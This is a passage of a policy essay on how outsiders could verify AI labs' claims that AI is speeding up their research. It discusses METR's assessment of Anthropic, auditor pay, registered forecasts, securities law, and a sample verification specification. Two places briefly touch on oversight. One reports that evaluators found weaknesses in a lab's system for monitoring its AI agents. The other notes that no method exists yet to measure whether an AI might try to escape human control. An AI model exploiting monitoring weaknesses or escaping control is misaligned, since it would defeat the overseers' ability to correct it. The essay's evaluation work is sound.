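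Asking employees is also unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The 19 percent figure is out of date because models have improved so much since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

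Three other measures would be more informative:

- **Research output per unit of computing power.** Suppose a lab needed 100 units of computation to reach a certain test score in January and needs only 25 in December. Its methods have become four times as efficient. If the same gain used to take two years, they are improving twice as fast. This separates better research from a bigger budget for chips.
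- **Trials with and without AI.** Evaluators would assign research tasks at random, as in METR's study, and compare the results. METR later had trouble repeating its trial because some developers didn't want to work without AI, so a lab might have to require its staff to take part.
- **Scores of unreleased models.** Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they had made a single jump and then gone on improving at the old rate. Scores from internal models made that much harder to believe.

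Anthropic has already run something like a trial. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. An outside evaluator could repeat the comparison with research sessions picked at random and judges who didn't know which choice was Claude's.

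### Ten times the labor, twice the progress

People often quote two different figures for the speed-up at Anthropic. Staff have said informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast. Cotra's calculation shows how both could be right.

A lab's models improve because it uses more computation in training and because it finds better methods. Suppose each accounted for half of its progress before AI helped. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

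Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, which gives a range of roughly four to nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

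That is close to what the staff say, but the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right. The calculation rests on guesses about how labor and computing power combine, and the staff figure has the weaknesses of any self-report. The calculation is more useful as a reason to be careful with headlines. If a chief executive says AI has made the company's researchers ten times as productive, a journalist should ask how much faster the models are improving.

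### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5 is the closest anyone has come to a real check of such claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing staff about fifteen times and examining internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

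Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

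METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

The assessment meets some of the five requirements better than others. METR had extensive data and took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It was free to state its main conclusions and to say whether a finding depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. But the removed material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, so readers have to trust METR on the evidence that would best separate the effects of research from those of spending on chips.

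Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. This split is one of the three things Anthropic itself proposed measuring for the public, and it had said outside evaluators would monitor such measures.

METR's finding still deserves more weight than the company's word. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they apparently changed their minds because of the evidence. But METR exists to warn the public about dangerous AI, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes its work seem more important. An aide might reasonably treat METR as an informed source with some leanings.

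Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as Amodei had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Evaluators who stay at a company can notice when it changes a definition or stops collecting a number, which someone on a short visit may miss.

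### Auditors, government testers and the Accord

**Auditors paid by the company.** Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both allow labs to pay the outsiders who assess them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows how much the method of payment can matter. The experiment assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and occasionally rechecked their readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A law on AI audits could copy all three changes. Rechecking a finding about research speed would be harder than remeasuring a smokestack's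 emissions, but a second team could rerun the analysis.

**Government testing bodies.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test leading models, and Anthropic has given both continuing access to its systems. Taxpayers pay their staff, who have expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence that private groups lack. But they mostly test what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network. These tests don't show how fast a lab's research is going. Their access also depends largely on companies' consent, and governments may keep the results secret.

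**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so a company that admitted to having weak auditors or none would face only embarrassment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. For now, the accord is useful mainly because journalists can ask every signer who its auditors are, who pays them and what they may publish.

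### Disclosure, registered forecasts and securities law

**Disclosure and whistleblower laws.** Besides its reporting requirements, California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large lab. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A researcher who trains models and knows that a published number is wrong might have to rely on other laws for protection.

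**Registered forecasts.** A lab can commit itself to a forecast without revealing it. It gives an outside body a sealed copy, or publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. When the forecast date arrives, the lab opens the file and anyone can score it. This would take little extra work for Anthropic, which already makes such forecasts and let METR see those for a future model's scores. The method fails if a lab files ten forecasts and opens only the best one, so the outside body has to publish how many it holds and open them all. Even then, the method can't show whether the lab measured its results honestly, only how well it predicted them.

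**Securities law.** Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize it. A false claim about the present, such as the share of research that AI now leads, is easier to challenge than a forecast. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That protection doesn't cover statements in an initial public offering, so Anthropic took a greater legal risk by putting the sentence about its threshold in the prospectus than it would by putting the same sentence in a later essay.

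Employees can also report a misleading statement to the commission. If this leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they may receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. But the law is meant to protect investors, so a lab that misled Congress without affecting its share price might owe them nothing. A lawsuit can also still be going when the forecast period ends.

| Design | Measures defined in advance | Raw data | Pay and tenure outside company control | Freedom to publish | Consequence for false reports |
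|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Partly; the company dropped one | Extensive | Pay yes, tenure no | Conclusions, but not most key evidence | Little beyond lost reputation |
| Company-paid auditors | If the law sets them | If the law requires it | No | If the law allows it | Possible loss of license |
| US and UK testing bodies | For misuse more than research speed | Models, mostly by agreement | Yes, though politicians control budgets | Governments decide | Lying to a US agency is a crime |
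| White House Accord | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies | None in law |
| Disclosure and whistleblower laws | Few | Only what someone reveals | Does not apply | Yes | Fines, so far small |
| Registered forecasts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after the date | Lost reputation |
| Securities law | No | Through a lawsuit | Yes | Through a lawsuit | Damages and penalties |

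No single design meets every requirement, but combining designs can fill the gaps in each. A registered forecast sets the measure in advance, an evaluator with access collects the data, and securities law punishes some lies.

### Pay, independence and the revolving door

Karpf asks who will pay the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that, he argues, will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Evaluators who earn as much will be taking money from people who have also invested in the company.

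He is right about the temptation. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, METR disclosed it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work, but the next person to get an offer might accept.

But good pay doesn't have to come from the lab or its investors. Twenty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, which comes to at least $400 million a year combined. A levy on all frontier labs could cover the twenty evaluators by raising 2 percent of $400 million a year, and no lab could threaten to stop paying. The law could also forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with a lab while they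 assess it and for a year afterward.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw from many assessments if it followed accountants' rules, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the company being assessed as a conflict of interest.

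METR's published work is evidence against part of this. It rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and disputed whether the company had crossed its threshold in another. With Redwood Research, it also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. A captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. But this work doesn't address the objection about authority, which the cancelled check on computing power supports. METR itself warns that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

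### Bank examiners and Enron

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, so their remaining dispute is about how much influence the industry should have over the terms.

Legal authority has not always made bank examiners tough. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She later released recordings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. A court dismissed her lawsuit over the firing, but the recordings suggest that people who work beside a company every day can become deferential even when the public pays them. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they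 supervised. It also keeps most of their findings confidential, so evaluators who copied the banking model exactly would tell the public less than METR did.

Karpf thinks Amodei's plan looks more like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. It had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. But federal law required the audit, so Enron is better evidence about how money affects auditors than about how auditing works without government involvement.

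Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect them. The same concern applies more to Accenture than to METR, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. An evaluator with that much at stake in a company's success shouldn't settle disputed claims about it.

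### Secrecy, premature audits and politics

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a sincere safety concern, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods would speed it up further. Publishing them would also help competitors, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

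A judge or another neutral person with a security clearance could review each proposed redaction and allow only those that protect a specific secret. Evaluators could publish rounded figures immediately and most of the underlying data a year or two later, when competitors would gain less from it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more direct suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the full evidence in a closed session. Members might leak it or quote it selectively, but they would no longer have to vote based on a summary.

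Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. These are good reasons to begin with something narrow, like the speed of research. It is easier to measure than the risk of losing control, and two teams with the same records should get similar answers.

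Government could also abuse an inspection system. The US testing center is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June. Officials could demand an inspection of a company they disliked, or use an evaluator's finding as a pretext to punish it. The evaluators should therefore use the same measures at every lab, send their findings to the public, Congress and the company at the same time, and have no power to block a model. Regulators and courts would decide separately how to respond to the findings.

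### A specification for checking one claim

The example forecast below matters to anyone worried about a fast takeoff. A lab could accept most of these terms by contract now, but the levy and the fines would need a law. All figures are illustrative.

- **Claim:** By December 31, 2027, the lab's training methods will be improving at least four times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly because of AI. The lab gives this a probability of 60 percent.
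- **Registration:** The lab lodges the claim, its probability and its expected figure for each quarter with an outside body by January 31, 2027. The body publishes them all.
- **Main measure:** Evaluators track how much computation the lab needs to reach fixed scores on a set of tests. They write half of the tests themselves and keep them secret from the lab. If the computation needed used to halve every eight months, it now has to halve every two.
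- **Trial:** Evaluators pick 200 research tasks at random from the lab's plans, each expected to take a person two days. Staff do half with AI and half without. Judges who don't know which is which grade the results. The half without AI takes about 200 working days, less than one researcher's year.
- **Data:** Evaluators can read training logs, records of computing use and test scores for every large model, including unreleased ones. They choose which records to examine, and the lab can't cancel a check once it has begun.
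- **People:** Ten evaluators serve three-year terms at $400,000 a year. A levy on all frontier labs pays the $4 million. Evaluators own no shares in AI companies and can't work for a lab they have assessed until a year after they leave.
- **Publication:** The estimated speed and its margin of error come out every six months, and the lab can't remove them. A retired judge rules on other redactions within 14 days. Redacted evidence becomes public after 18 months unless the judge finds a continuing security risk.
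- **Penalties:** A senior executive signs the data and is personally liable for knowing falsehoods. The lab pays a daily fine, set as a share of its revenue, for withholding records.
- **Scoring:** The claim counts as true if the evaluators' best estimate for the last quarter of 2027 is at least four and the trial indicates that AI caused most of the gain. The lab's Brier score is then 0.16, or 0.36 if the claim is false. A second team repeats the analysis before anyone announces the result.
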